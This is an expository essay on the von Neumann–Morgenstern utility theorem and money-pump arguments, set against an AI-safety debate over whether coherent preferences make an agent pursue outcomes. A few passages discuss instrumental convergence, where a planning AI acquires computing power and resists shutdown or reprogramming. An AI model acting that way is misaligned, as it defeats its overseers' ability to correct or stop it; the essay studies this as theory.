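# Does having coherent preferences make an agent pursue outcomes? What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does and does not show

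## The question and the terms it needs

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices fit together. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published it in 1944. It concerns an agent that ranks gambles. Suppose the ranking meets four conditions, known as the VNM axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Then we can give every prize a number so that the agent ranks one gamble above another exactly when the first has the higher average number, with each prize weighted by its probability. The number is the prize's utility, and the average is the gamble's expected utility.

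Some writers on artificial intelligence go much further. They argue that a capable agent will have coherent preferences, meaning preferences that satisfy the axioms, and that an agent with such preferences maximizes expected utility. They conclude that it will make plans to bring about the outcomes it values, which may well include plans to keep itself running and to gather resources. For the early steps, people usually cite *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), where Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that a sufficiently advanced AI would reason in probabilities. The dispute over the last step goes back to *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018).

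People disagree about the inference because the theorem does not limit what counts as an outcome. An outcome can be the state of the world next year or a sequence of the agent's own acts. Defenders of the inference assume, or argue on other grounds, that a capable agent will care how the world turns out. Critics reply that the conclusion depends on this premise, which does not follow from the axioms.

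### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference is a comparison. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent that prefers A to B takes A to be "more desirable or choice-worthy". The basic relation is "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers A to B if it counts A at least as good as B but not B at least as good as A. It is indifferent if it counts each at least as good as the other.

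"Preference" has a thin sense and a thick sense. In the thin sense, which economists call revealed preference, a preference is just a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose. In the thick sense, it is a judgment that explains the choice. Most philosophers use the thick sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A vending machine arguably has preferences in the thin sense, and they are automatically complete because the machine always does one thing or another. Whether it has any in the thick sense is open to question. An argument can go wrong by starting with preferences in the thin sense, which almost anything has, and concluding that an agent cares about something in the thick sense.

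A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The probabilities add up to one, and a sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability one. An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences are about, and it need not be how something ends, as the word suggests in ordinary speech. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) states the theorem for any finite set of outcomes. His example is the set of complete courses of events, from the first step to the last.

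A utility function gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery L is then

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ and u(oᵢ) is its utility. The encyclopedia's example has someone choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Let the utilities be 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.75, so this person would rather have Bangkok for certain. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.9 and beats Bangkok. At exactly three quarters the person is indifferent. The scale itself is arbitrary: utilities of 5, 4 and 1 would give the same ranking of every lottery.

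The holidaymaker need not have done any of this arithmetic. The theorem yields a description that fits the preferences, and in Levine's words the agent behaves "as if" it were maximizing. But people also use "expected-utility maximizer" for something that carries out a procedure. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines maximizing expected utility as the strategy of giving every outcome a value, estimating how probable each outcome is given each available action, and taking the action with the best average. Anna Salamon, in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, uses "VNM agent" for an entity that has a fixed utility function and will always pick the option with the most expected utility unless something interferes with its circuitry. Such an agent fits the theorem's description, but it doesn't follow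 that everything that fits the description is such an agent. The inference from coherence to planning can therefore go wrong before the question of outcomes comes up.

### States and histories

A world state is how the world is at one moment. A history is the whole sequence of states, or of observations and actions, over time. In chess, the position on the board is a state and the written record of the game is a history. Two games can reach the same final position by different moves. A player who cares only about giving checkmate has no reason to prefer either game, but a player who wants to win by sacrificing the queen might. No ranking of final positions can express that preference, because the final position does not show how the queen was lost.

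Levine uses two related notions, history and complete trajectory. At any step, the agent's history contains everything it has observed and done so far. A complete trajectory also contains the states of the world that the agent never saw. The agent can base its actions only on its history, but its utility function may range over whole trajectories.

An internal state is a state of the agent's own memory or computation, such as the value in a register or the agent's confidence in a claim. A real agent is physically part of the world, so a full description of the world would include the contents of its memory. A preference about an internal state can therefore be a preference about a world state. Formal models often treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on, which is convenient. In Levine's model, for instance, the world has a hidden state and the agent separately keeps a belief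 about that state.

### Choosing by predicted results

An agent is outcome-directed if it predicts, at least roughly, what its available actions would lead to, and those predictions determine which action it chooses. "Outcome" has its everyday sense here, a result that comes about after the action. A system can lack outcome-directed agency under this definition, and the question would have no content otherwise.

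A chess program that searches ahead clearly pursues outcomes, within its small world. For each legal move, it works out the positions that could follow the opponent's replies and scores them, then plays the move whose worst continuation scores best. If a programmer reverses the scoring so that being checkmated scores best, the program's moves change accordingly. The knee-jerk reflex does not pursue outcomes. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the leg kicks even if the foot will hit the doctor's shin, because nothing on the path from tendon to spinal cord to muscle works out where the foot will land.

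We may not be able to tell the two apart from behaviour alone. A second chess program could hold a table with one stored move for every position. If somebody copied those moves from the searching program, both programs would play identical chess. The planning happened when the table was made, and the second program only looks up the results. If the aim of the game were reversed, it would keep playing the old moves.

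A thermostat is a harder case because it does seem to pursue a temperature. Levine proposes rewiring it so that its output drives an air conditioner instead of a heater. Each time the room cools, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. To keep succeeding after changes like this, a system would need some model of what its actions cause. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, similarly argues that a system can correct for disturbances and return to its set condition without anticipating anything, but that agency in the paper's strong sense requires adjusting to "what has not yet occurred". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari in which one criterion is whether a system predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions in its decisions.

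Planning is a matter of degree. A system may look one step ahead or fifty, and it may plan some actions and produce others by habit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic doubt. It argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or from its inner workings, and that anyone who claims to have found it is only reporting how well some formal model fits the system. This is a serious worry for trained AI systems, because nobody wrote down how they work. It is less serious for an imagined agent, because whoever imagines the agent can stipulate how it picks its actions.

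Planning for results matters so much in this debate largely because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same means. A machine built to make paperclips and a machine built to map a branch of mathematics would both get further with more computing power, and neither could make progress once someone had switched it off. If each chooses by predicted results, each has some reason to stay on and to acquire more hardware, although nobody gave it either aim. In a reply to Salamon's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces this tendency to caring about the future, provided the agent has no other concerns that override it. He also suggests that people who talk of acting "somewhat like VNM-agents" would be clearer if they said "care about what will happen in the future". That is probably what many of them mean, but it is much more than the theorem's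 axioms require.

### Results inside, results outside, and process

Preferences can be about at least three different things:

- External results: the agent prefers that a certain bridge be standing next year.
- Internal results: it prefers that one of its memory cells hold the value 1 tomorrow.
- Process: it prefers to decide by a certain method now, say by weighing each option twice, whatever comes of it.

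The last two are different, although both concern the agent itself. Whether a preference is about something inside or outside the agent is a separate question from whether it is about a result or a process. The memory cell is inside the agent, but its value tomorrow is still a result, which the agent may be able to secure by acting today, for example by copying the value to a backup or stopping someone from wiping the memory. A process preference can also concern outward conduct. Someone who prefers to speak politely now, regardless of what the politeness achieves, has a preference about how to act in the outside world.

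Preferences for internal results also appear in neuroscience. Levine describes active inference, a theory in which an agent scores its possible policies by how well the observations it expects match those it would like to receive, and by how much it expects to learn from those observations about the hidden state of the world. In his account, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer values information only as a means to something else, whereas the active-inference agent values it directly. Levine calls this a value placed on what the agent learns "rather than on what the world does". What the agent learns is a future state of its own beliefs, so this is a preference for an internal result, and the agent can act on it by predicting how much it would learn from each action.

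Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, makes a slightly different main distinction, between preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, ideally long after, and preferences about anything else, including what happens along the way. His example of the second kind is an AI that wants humans to remain in control throughout. That preference is not only about the final state, but it isn't a process preference in the sense used here, because whether humans are still in control next month is a result of what the AI does today, and the AI could plan for it. In the comments on the post, Byrnes also distinguishes whether a preference refers to this particular agent from whether it is purely about future states. He holds that all four combinations are possible and that instrumental convergence depends only on the preference being about future states.

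A process preference can become a result preference when it concerns the future. An agent might prefer to weigh each option twice. If this preference is only about how it decides now, it gives the agent no reason to protect itself against being reprogrammed tonight. But if the agent prefers to be weighing options twice next year, it does have a reason, because its future way of deciding is a result that reprogramming could prevent.

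An exchange under Salamon's post shows how easy it is to confuse these ideas. Salamon listed several assumptions she took the theorem to rest on, including that the agent cares only about the external world and not about how it makes decisions. Oliver Habryka replied that the axioms rely on only one item on her list, independence, and that her other contrast cases seemed compatible with them. Salamon then explained that she had been asking what an agent needs to base its choices on their anticipated external consequences. Habryka is right about the axioms as written. Salamon's list is better read as an account of a different subject, agency directed at outcomes in the external world.

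It helps, then, to ask three separate questions about any agent, real or imagined:

1. Do its preferences satisfy the VNM axioms?
2. Over what set of outcomes do they satisfy them?
3. Does the agent choose its actions by predicting results, inside itself or outside?

The first question can't be answered without the second, because the same choices can look coherent or incoherent depending on what counts as an outcome. A person who strictly prefers apples to pears on Monday and pears to apples on Tuesday has no consistent ranking of fruit, but may have a consistent ranking of fruit-on-a-given-day. The third question needs its own answer because the holidaymaker could rank every lottery over Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam consistently and still never book a flight.

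## A chooser ranking three prizes: what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Suppose someone can win a car (A), a bicycle (B) or a bus ticket (C). She prefers A to B and B to C. If we offer her either B for certain or a gamble between A and C, she takes the gamble when the chance of A is high and takes B when it is low. She is indifferent when the gamble offers a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C.

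If her preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, these facts fix her ranking of every lottery over the three prizes. Take a lottery that pays A with probability 20%, B with probability 70% and C with probability 10%. Compared with getting B for certain, it adds a chance of something better and a smaller chance of something worse, so it isn't obvious which option is better, and she may never have thought about it. But the axioms require her to prefer the lottery, and the proof of the theorem shows how to work out what else they require.

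Von Neumann and Morgenstern presented the theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Most economists then treated utility only as a ranking. They would say that a person liked tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk, but not that the step from milk to coffee was larger than the step from coffee to tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed comparing the steps using a gamble. If the person prefers a cup of coffee to a glass that is equally likely to contain tea or milk, the step from milk to coffee is the larger one. They stated the axioms in the first edition and promised a proof in a journal, but instead published it as an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

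### The four axioms

Let L, M and N be lotteries. We write L ≿ M if the agent considers L at least as good as M, L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M if it is indifferent. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives the agent L with probability p and N otherwise, and we multiply out the probabilities to get a single lottery over prizes. For example, an equal mixture of B and the 60/40 gamble gives A with probability 30%, B with probability 50% and C with probability 20%.

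- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≿ M or M ≿ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.
- Independence: for any L, M and N, and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness requires the agent to prefer one lottery or be indifferent in every pair, including pairs that nobody will ever offer it. An agent with no opinion about some pair violates completeness. Transitivity requires the agent's comparisons to form a single ranking.

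Continuity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will still prefer A to B when there is a small enough chance of getting C instead of A. If A is two pounds, B is one pound and C is death, the agent must accept some tiny risk of death for the extra pound. Some people find this absurd, and others point out that we risk death by crossing roads for smaller gains. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, describes the condition as requiring that no gamble be infinitely better or worse than another.

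For independence, Lopez-Wild imagines a biased coin. The agent gets N on tails whatever it chose, and L or M on heads, depending on its choice. Since the choice makes no difference on tails, the agent should choose as it would between L and M alone. The axiom is an "if and only if", so it must hold in both directions. This excludes someone who cares only whether she has any chance of winning A. She is indifferent between a 10% chance and a 90% chance of A, with C otherwise, and prefers either to C for certain. Mixing the same option into two others never reverses her preference between them, but it can turn a strict preference into indifference. For example, she prefers A to C, but if each is mixed half and half with A, she is indifferent between the results.

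Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list of axioms differs from this one. The letters in their axioms stood for levels of utility, so two equally good prizes counted as the same thing. Part of what we now call independence was built into that convention rather than stated as a separate axiom.

### The theorem in both directions

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number u such that, for any two lotteries,

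L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

In the example, we can set u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.6 and u(C) = 0. The 20/70/10 lottery then has expected utility 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.62. Getting B for certain has expected utility 0.6, so the chooser must prefer the lottery.

The easy direction of the theorem is that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Any two numbers can be compared, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so the ranking is complete and transitive. The expected utility of a mixture is p times the expected utility of one lottery plus (1 − p) times that of the other. If L and M are each mixed with N in the same proportions, we can subtract N's contribution from both sides and divide by p, which leaves the comparison between L and M, as independence requires. Continuity holds because, if L ranks above M and M above N, a mixture of L and N ranks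 above M when the probability of L is close enough to 1, and below M when it is close enough to 0.

So preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they fit the formula. As Lopez-Wild explains, economists can therefore test whether people behave like expected-utility maximizers by checking the axioms, and any violation counts against the hypothesis.

Like the holidaymaker's scale, this one is arbitrary only in its zero and its unit. If u represents the preferences, another function u′ represents them in the same way exactly when u′ = au + b, with a > 0. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit follows the same rule. Let a = 50 and b = 10. The prizes now have utilities 60, 40 and 10, and the 20/70/10 lottery scores 41, still slightly more than B. The ratio between gaps stays fixed, so on any permitted scale the step from C to B is 60% of the step from C to A. Squaring the original numbers would preserve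 the order of the prizes but misrepresent her preferences over gambles. B would have utility 0.36 while the 60/40 gamble still had 0.6, although she is indifferent between them. We also cannot add up or compare two people's utilities without some further convention, since each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit.

### How the proof works

The harder direction starts from the preferences and constructs the utilities. We set u(A) = 1 for the best prize, A, and u(C) = 0 for the worst, C. We then use gambles between A and C to measure the utility of the prize ranked between them.

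We must also check that she always prefers a higher chance of A when C makes up the rest. Take a 62% chance of A and a 60% chance, and treat each gamble as a draw from 100 tickets. Sixty tickets give A in both gambles, and 38 give C in both. The remaining two give A in the 62% gamble and C in the 60% gamble. By independence, we can ignore the 98 shared tickets. She prefers A to C, so she prefers the 62% gamble.

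Next we find where B lies between C and A. By continuity, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other is worse. As the chance of A rises, the gambles switch from worse than B to better than B only once. Let r be the probability at the boundary. If the gamble at r were strictly better than B, then by continuity we could mix in a little more C and still have something better than B, so the boundary would be lower than r. The same argument with A in place of C shows that the gamble at r cannot be strictly worse. By completeness, she is therefore indifferent between B and the gamble at r, and we set u(B) = r. Our chooser has already told us that r is 0.6.

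Because she is indifferent between B and the 60/40 gamble, independence lets us replace the 70% chance of B in the 20/70/10 lottery with a 70% chance of playing that gamble. This raises the chance of A from 20% to 62% (20 + 0.7 × 60) and the chance of C from 10% to 38% (10 + 0.7 × 40). She is therefore indifferent between the original lottery and a 62/38 gamble. She prefers the 62/38 gamble to the 60/40 gamble, which she considers exactly as good as B, so by transitivity she prefers the 20/70/10 lottery to B.

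The same substitution turns any lottery that pays A with probability a and B with probability b into a gamble with a chance a + 0.6b of winning A. She ranks lotteries by this number, which is the lottery's expected utility. The formula is linear in the probabilities because B is exchanged for A and C at the same rate in every lottery. For example, taking ten percentage points from B and giving six to A and four to C leaves her exactly as well off, whatever lottery she started from. With more prizes, we would place each additional one on the scale by finding another point of indifference, so n prizes take n − 2 measurements.

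In 1953 the mathematicians I. N. Herstein and John Milnor simplified the argument further. According to Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, they wanted a version that needed no assumptions about the topology of the set of lotteries, meaning which lotteries count as close to each other, so they used only the operation of mixing. Their objects could be anything, provided that any two can be mixed in any proportion and the mixing follows a few rules, such as that a mixture containing 100% of x is x. Qin and Shubik (2015) list Herstein and Milnor's three axioms. The first combines completeness and transitivity, and the second is a form of continuity. The third is a seemingly weak version of independence, which says that if x and z are equally good, then a half-and-half mixture of x with y is as good as a half-and-half mixture of z with y. The general independence rule follows from this half-and-half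 case.

Herstein and Milnor's rules also assume less about gambles whose prizes are gambles. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, gives two examples. The first gamble gives a quarter chance of $3 and otherwise a gamble that pays $1 a third of the time and $2 the rest. The second swaps the $1 and the $3. Overall, both give a quarter chance of $1, a half chance of $2 and a quarter chance of $3, but the rules of mixing don't make them the same object. The theorem still holds and gives both the same expected utility. Mongin doubts that the extra generality is worth much, since a framework this weak cannot represent a one-stage lottery over three different prizes, such as the chooser's 20/70/10 lottery.

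### The Allais choices

Most rival theories of choice under risk drop or weaken independence, partly because of a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which somebody draws a ball from an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green and one blue. The table shows what each of four gambles pays.

| Gamble | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
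|---|---|---|---|
| W | £0 | £1000 | £1000 |
| X | £0 | £1200 | £0 |
| Y | £1000 | £1000 | £1000 |
| Z | £1000 | £1200 | £0 |

Many people choose X over W. They will probably win nothing either way, and a 19% chance of £1200 looks better than a 20% chance of £1000. Many of the same people choose Y over Z, because Y gives them £1000 for certain.

No utilities for the sums of money can fit both choices. Set u(£0) = 0, as we may. If X is better than W, then

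0.19 u(£1200) > 0.20 u(£1000).

If Y is better than Z, then u(£1000) > 0.80 u(£1000) + 0.19 u(£1200). Subtracting 0.80 u(£1000) from both sides gives

0.20 u(£1000) > 0.19 u(£1200),

which contradicts the first inequality. It makes no difference how much or how little the person values an extra £200, because the argument works for any utilities.

The table shows that the axiom that has failed is independence. W and X pay the same if the ball is red, and so do Y and Z. If the ball is green or blue, W pays the same as Y, and X pays the same as Z. So both questions involve the same comparison, mixed with an 80% chance of an irrelevant payoff, which is £0 in one case and £1000 in the other. Independence requires the same answer to both.

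Some philosophers and economists conclude that the usual pattern of choice is a mistake, while others have built theories that allow it. Lopez-Wild cites Lara Buchak's theory, in which a risk-averse agent can give unlikely but very bad outcomes more weight than expected utility allows. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a different defense, that the table may not list everything the person cares about. Someone who picks Z and draws the blue ball has given up a certain £1000, and may feel much worse than someone who picks X and wins nothing, which was likely anyway. If so, the two £0 entries in the blue column stand for different outcomes.

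If we treat an ordinary £0 and £0 with bitter regret as different outcomes, we can easily find utilities that fit the person's preferences. Let £1000 have utility 1, £1200 have 1.1, an ordinary £0 have 0, and £0 with bitter regret have −2. Then X scores 0.209 against 0.2 for W, and Y scores 1 against 0.989 for Z. The preferences seemed to violate the axioms when the outcomes were only sums of money, but they satisfy all four when the outcomes also include feelings.

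The same textbook describes a case due to the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. A lottery between two outcomes can never have a higher expected utility than both outcomes, so she violates the axioms if the outcomes are just "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it". She satisfies them if we count "Abbie gets it by a fair toss" as a separate outcome. But completeness then requires her to rank lotteries such as one that is certain to result in Abbie winning a toss that Ben might have won. It is hard to say what choosing that lottery would involve, or why anyone should have a view about it.

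If we may redescribe one outcome as two whenever somebody's choices seem inconsistent, the axioms rule out less and less behaviour. A theorist who wants them to rule something out has to decide in advance which differences between outcomes count, because the axioms don't specify this.

### Maximizing "as if"

The proof derives utilities from preferences. B has utility 0.6 only because the chooser was indifferent between B and a 60% chance of A. Explaining that indifference by saying that B has utility 0.6 is therefore circular, unless we have independent evidence that she attaches such a number to B.

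In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier concludes that "maximize expected utility" is misleading as advice. Someone who violates the axioms has no utility function of the required kind, so there is nothing to maximize. For someone who satisfies them, whatever she most prefers already has the highest expected utility, so the advice gives her nothing further to do. Dreier thinks the real norm is to satisfy the axioms.

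This is right about the standard of rationality, but the formula can still help our chooser think. She may have firm views about A, B and C and about the 60/40 gamble, but none about the 20/70/10 lottery. By calculating the lottery's expected utility, 0.62, she can work out which view of it would fit those she already holds. She could also decide that she dislikes the result and revise her opinion of the 60/40 gamble instead, and the theorem gives her no reason to prefer either course.

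Like Dreier, the philosopher James Joyce rejects the formula as advice. Lopez-Wild quotes him as writing that "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure". The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage similarly held that the hypothesis that people behave as if they compared expected utilities should be judged by how well it predicts choices, whether or not anyone actually makes the comparison.

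In an opposing tradition, which Lopez-Wild calls mentalist, utilities and probabilities are real features of a mind. Researchers in Bayesian cognitive science, for instance, often assume that some part of the brain represents these quantities and computes with them. On this view, the proof describes a way to measure something that was already there. The theorem is compatible with both readings and, as with the two chess programs, we cannot tell from the choices alone which is correct.

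### The utility of gambling

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were uneasy about how much they had proved. "Have we not shown too much?" they asked. People had long questioned whether a reasonable person must value gambles by their averages, yet a few harmless-looking axioms implied exactly that. One reason for doubt was that somebody might enjoy or dislike the mere act of taking a chance.

Suppose our chooser finds gambling thrilling, so we give every gamble a bonus of 0.05 on top of its expected utility. A 99% chance of A with a 1% chance of C now scores 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04, while A for certain scores only 1. She would therefore choose the gamble over A for certain, although the two options differ only in a 1% chance of getting C instead of A, and she prefers A to C. This violates independence. A smaller bonus would violate it too, since we could make the chance of C smaller still.

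Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that they had not set out to exclude a love of gambling. They thought the rule that came closest to doing so was the one that treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same final probabilities. Someone who enjoys suspense might well care about the number of stages. Still, they considered the rule plausible, at least until psychology had more to offer economists, and they accepted the consequence that a "specific utility of gambling" could not "be formulated free of contradiction on this level". They said they had practically defined utility as the thing whose averages can legitimately be used in this way.

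An agent that satisfies the axioms can still love gambling, but the description of the outcomes has to include the gambling. "Winning the car in a lottery" and "being handed the car" would then be different prizes with different utilities. The same repair worked for Allais's example and for the mother with the coin. It applies to any preference about how a result comes about, including how the agent itself decides. Such a preference can be included in the outcomes or it can violate the axioms, but the formula has no separate term for it.

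### What the theorem leaves open

The proof uses the letters A, B and C only to mark places in an order, so the theorem puts no limit on what counts as an outcome. Whole histories and internal states, which later sections take up, satisfy its conditions just as the car does.

The theorem also leaves open how an agent arrives at its choices, which matters most when the calculation is hardest. Levine remarks that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, since an agent would have to maximize over an exponentially growing set of trajectories. A utility function can also exist without any program being able to compute it. With finitely many outcomes, we can write the function out as a list, but economists often work with infinite sets, such as all the points in a range of incomes. Lopez-Wild asks what conditions, beyond those of the theorem, would make the utility function computable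 there.

The theorem also does not explain where the probabilities come from. The chooser was told that she had a 60% chance of A, and we assumed she believed it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern understood probability as frequency in a long run of trials. This suits dice and roulette wheels much better than elections or wars, which do not repeat under the same conditions.

Savage's theorem of 1954 fills this gap by deriving the probabilities from the agent's preferences too. The agent ranks acts instead of lotteries. *Expected utility and mathematical expectation* (1990) describes the setup in terms of acts, consequences and states of nature, where the state determines which consequence each act leads to. Suppose our chooser prefers "A if it rains tomorrow, C if it doesn't" to "C if it rains, A if it doesn't". Since she likes A better than C, we can infer that she thinks rain more likely than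 not. Savage's axioms extend this idea so that her preferences determine a single probability for every event and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The theorem requires her to rank every way of assigning consequences to states, however far-fetched, and it requires infinitely many states.

Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker dropped the division into acts, states and consequences. Their agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they were true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. If our chooser learns that she will get either A or C, and considers A three times as likely as C given that news, the news has a utility of 0.75. "I take the bus" and "I weigh each option twice" are also propositions, so the ranking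 includes the agent's own acts and methods. However, the preferences determine less than in Savage's theorem, because several different pairs of probabilities and utilities generally fit the same ranking.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns a ranking at one moment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern deliberately put aside preferences between events at different times, and suggested treating all events as if they occurred at a single standard moment, preferably soon. We can get around this restriction by letting each outcome be a whole course of events. But the agent then ranks those courses of events today, and it may rank them differently tomorrow while satisfying the axioms on both days. Independence does not prevent this, because it concerns how the agent compares two mixtures before the coin has landed, not whether the agent will still want to carry out its plan afterwards. Any argument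 that an agent can be exploited through a series of trades must therefore add assumptions about how its choices at different times fit together.

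## A trader who goes in circles and a bettor whose odds do not add up: arguments from sure loss

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers agents whose preferences satisfy its axioms, but it gives no reason to satisfy them. It does not apply to someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she may not care. The usual way to show that she should care is to describe a situation in which her preferences make her lose something and gain nothing in return. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off by her own preferences. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by her own probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens.

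### Paying to go in circles

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a preference for onion pizza over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion. Suppose a restaurant customer with these preferences is about to be served a slice of mushroom, and she pays the waiter a penny to have pineapple instead. He then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both for free. She prefers what she is offered each time, so she accepts, and she ends up with the mushroom slice she started with and a penny less. If the waiter charges a penny for every swap, she loses three cents a round, and he can repeat the round as long as her preferences stay the same and she has money left.

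Her preferences violate transitivity, and no utilities can fit them, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher one than mushroom, and mushroom a higher one than onion. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have saved her the money. The argument gives her no reason to choose one such ranking over another.

*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the idea to a story that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Mr. S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the salary difference is large enough to matter. His head of department collects $25 for each change of contract.

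A cycle like this need not come from confusion. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the fullest defence of these arguments, describes someone who likes sweet coffee but wants to cut down on sugar. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so each time she takes the smaller amount. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. Each preference makes sense on its own, but together they form a cycle.

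### A customer who sees it coming

The pizza customer would do better if she knew what the waiter was planning. She would realize that if she accepted the onion slice, she would then swap it for mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she would stop at pineapple. She would have paid a penny for a slice she likes better than her first, and nobody would have exploited her.

Gustafsson accepts this reply to the standard pump. He also holds that a money pump proves nothing unless the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, because anyone can lose to somebody who knows more. So he rearranges the offers. In pizza terms, the customer has her mushroom slice and the waiter tells her that he will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

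1. She pays a penny and keeps the mushroom slice.
2. She swaps it for onion, free.
3. She swaps it for pineapple, free.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the pineapple. At the second offer, then, she would be choosing between onion now and pineapple later, and she would take the onion. So at the first offer she is choosing between mushroom less a penny and onion. She prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny, so she pays. She could have kept the same slice for nothing by refusing all three offers.

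Gustafsson puts the payment first for a technical reason. In another version that also works on an agent with foresight, the exploiter repeats each offer that the agent turns down. But in that version the agent has to predict what she would do after making an irrational choice, and someone who has just been irrational may have no grounds for trusting herself to choose rationally next time. When the payment comes first, the choice that her reasoning recommends ends the sequence, so she only has to trust herself to choose rationally as long as she has not yet made a mistake. Gustafsson also shows that if the agent's cycle would survive adding a penny to every option, a longer sequence of the same kind can cost her more than $1,000,000.

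### Paying before and after a coin toss

The money-pump argument for independence uses choices like those Allais described. Yudkowsky uses a simplified version with two pairs of gambles. In the first pair, 1A is $1 million for certain and 1B is a 90% chance of $5 million. In the second, 2A is a 50% chance of $1 million and 2B is a 45% chance of $5 million. Many people choose 1A and 2B. But the second pair is the first pair played only if a fair coin lands tails, so independence requires the same choice in both.

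Now suppose such a chooser sees a switch set to A. In a minute, someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, she is choosing between 2A and 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. She now has a 90% chance of $5 million but could have $1 million for certain, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. If the coin had landed heads, she would have lost only the first penny. Either way, she would have done better to leave the switch alone.

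Foresight defeats this pump too, because a chooser who knows that she will move the switch back has no reason to move it in the first place. Gustafsson's version avoids this problem by starting with the switch at B, where she wants it. She knows that if the coin lands tails, she will be able to move the switch to A for free, and that she would do so. She therefore has 2A in effect, although the switch currently gives her 2B. If somebody offers to lock the switch for a penny, she accepts, because she prefers 2B less a penny to 2A. But she could have had 2B for free by never touching the switch. However the coin and the gamble turn out, she is a penny poorer than if she had followed that plan.

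The urn choices from the previous section need a more elaborate pump. There, people chose X over W and Y over Z. Suppose a coin toss gives someone with these preferences W on heads and Z on tails, and she can then pay two pence to swap W for X or Z for Y. She would take either swap. Before the toss, though, she has a 40.5% chance of £0, a 50% chance of £1000 and a 9.5% chance of £1200, whether or not she will swap. She can foresee spending two pence without improving these chances, so she will pay one penny now to have the offers withdrawn, even though she could have refused everything for free. This argument also assumes that a gamble becomes worse if every prize in it becomes slightly worse and the chances stay the same. Gustafsson points out that even someone very averse to risk can accept this.

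These pumps only work against people whose preference reverses when we mix both options with a third. The axiom also forbids a strict preference from turning into indifference, and Gustafsson needs more assumptions, including transitivity and completeness, to exclude that. For continuity he claims only something close to a money pump. If the person who won't run any risk of death for an extra pound has two pounds and a tiny risk of death, he would pay a fixed amount to remove the risk, however tiny it was. This looks strange when the risk is one in a trillion, but he does get rid of the risk in return.

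### What the arguments need besides logic

None of this follows from the preferences alone. Gustafsson sets out his premises with unusual care, and the main ones are these:

- The agent cares about the goods and the money, and the description of the outcomes leaves out nothing else that it cares about.
- If it strictly prefers one thing to another, it would give up at least some tiny amount to get it.
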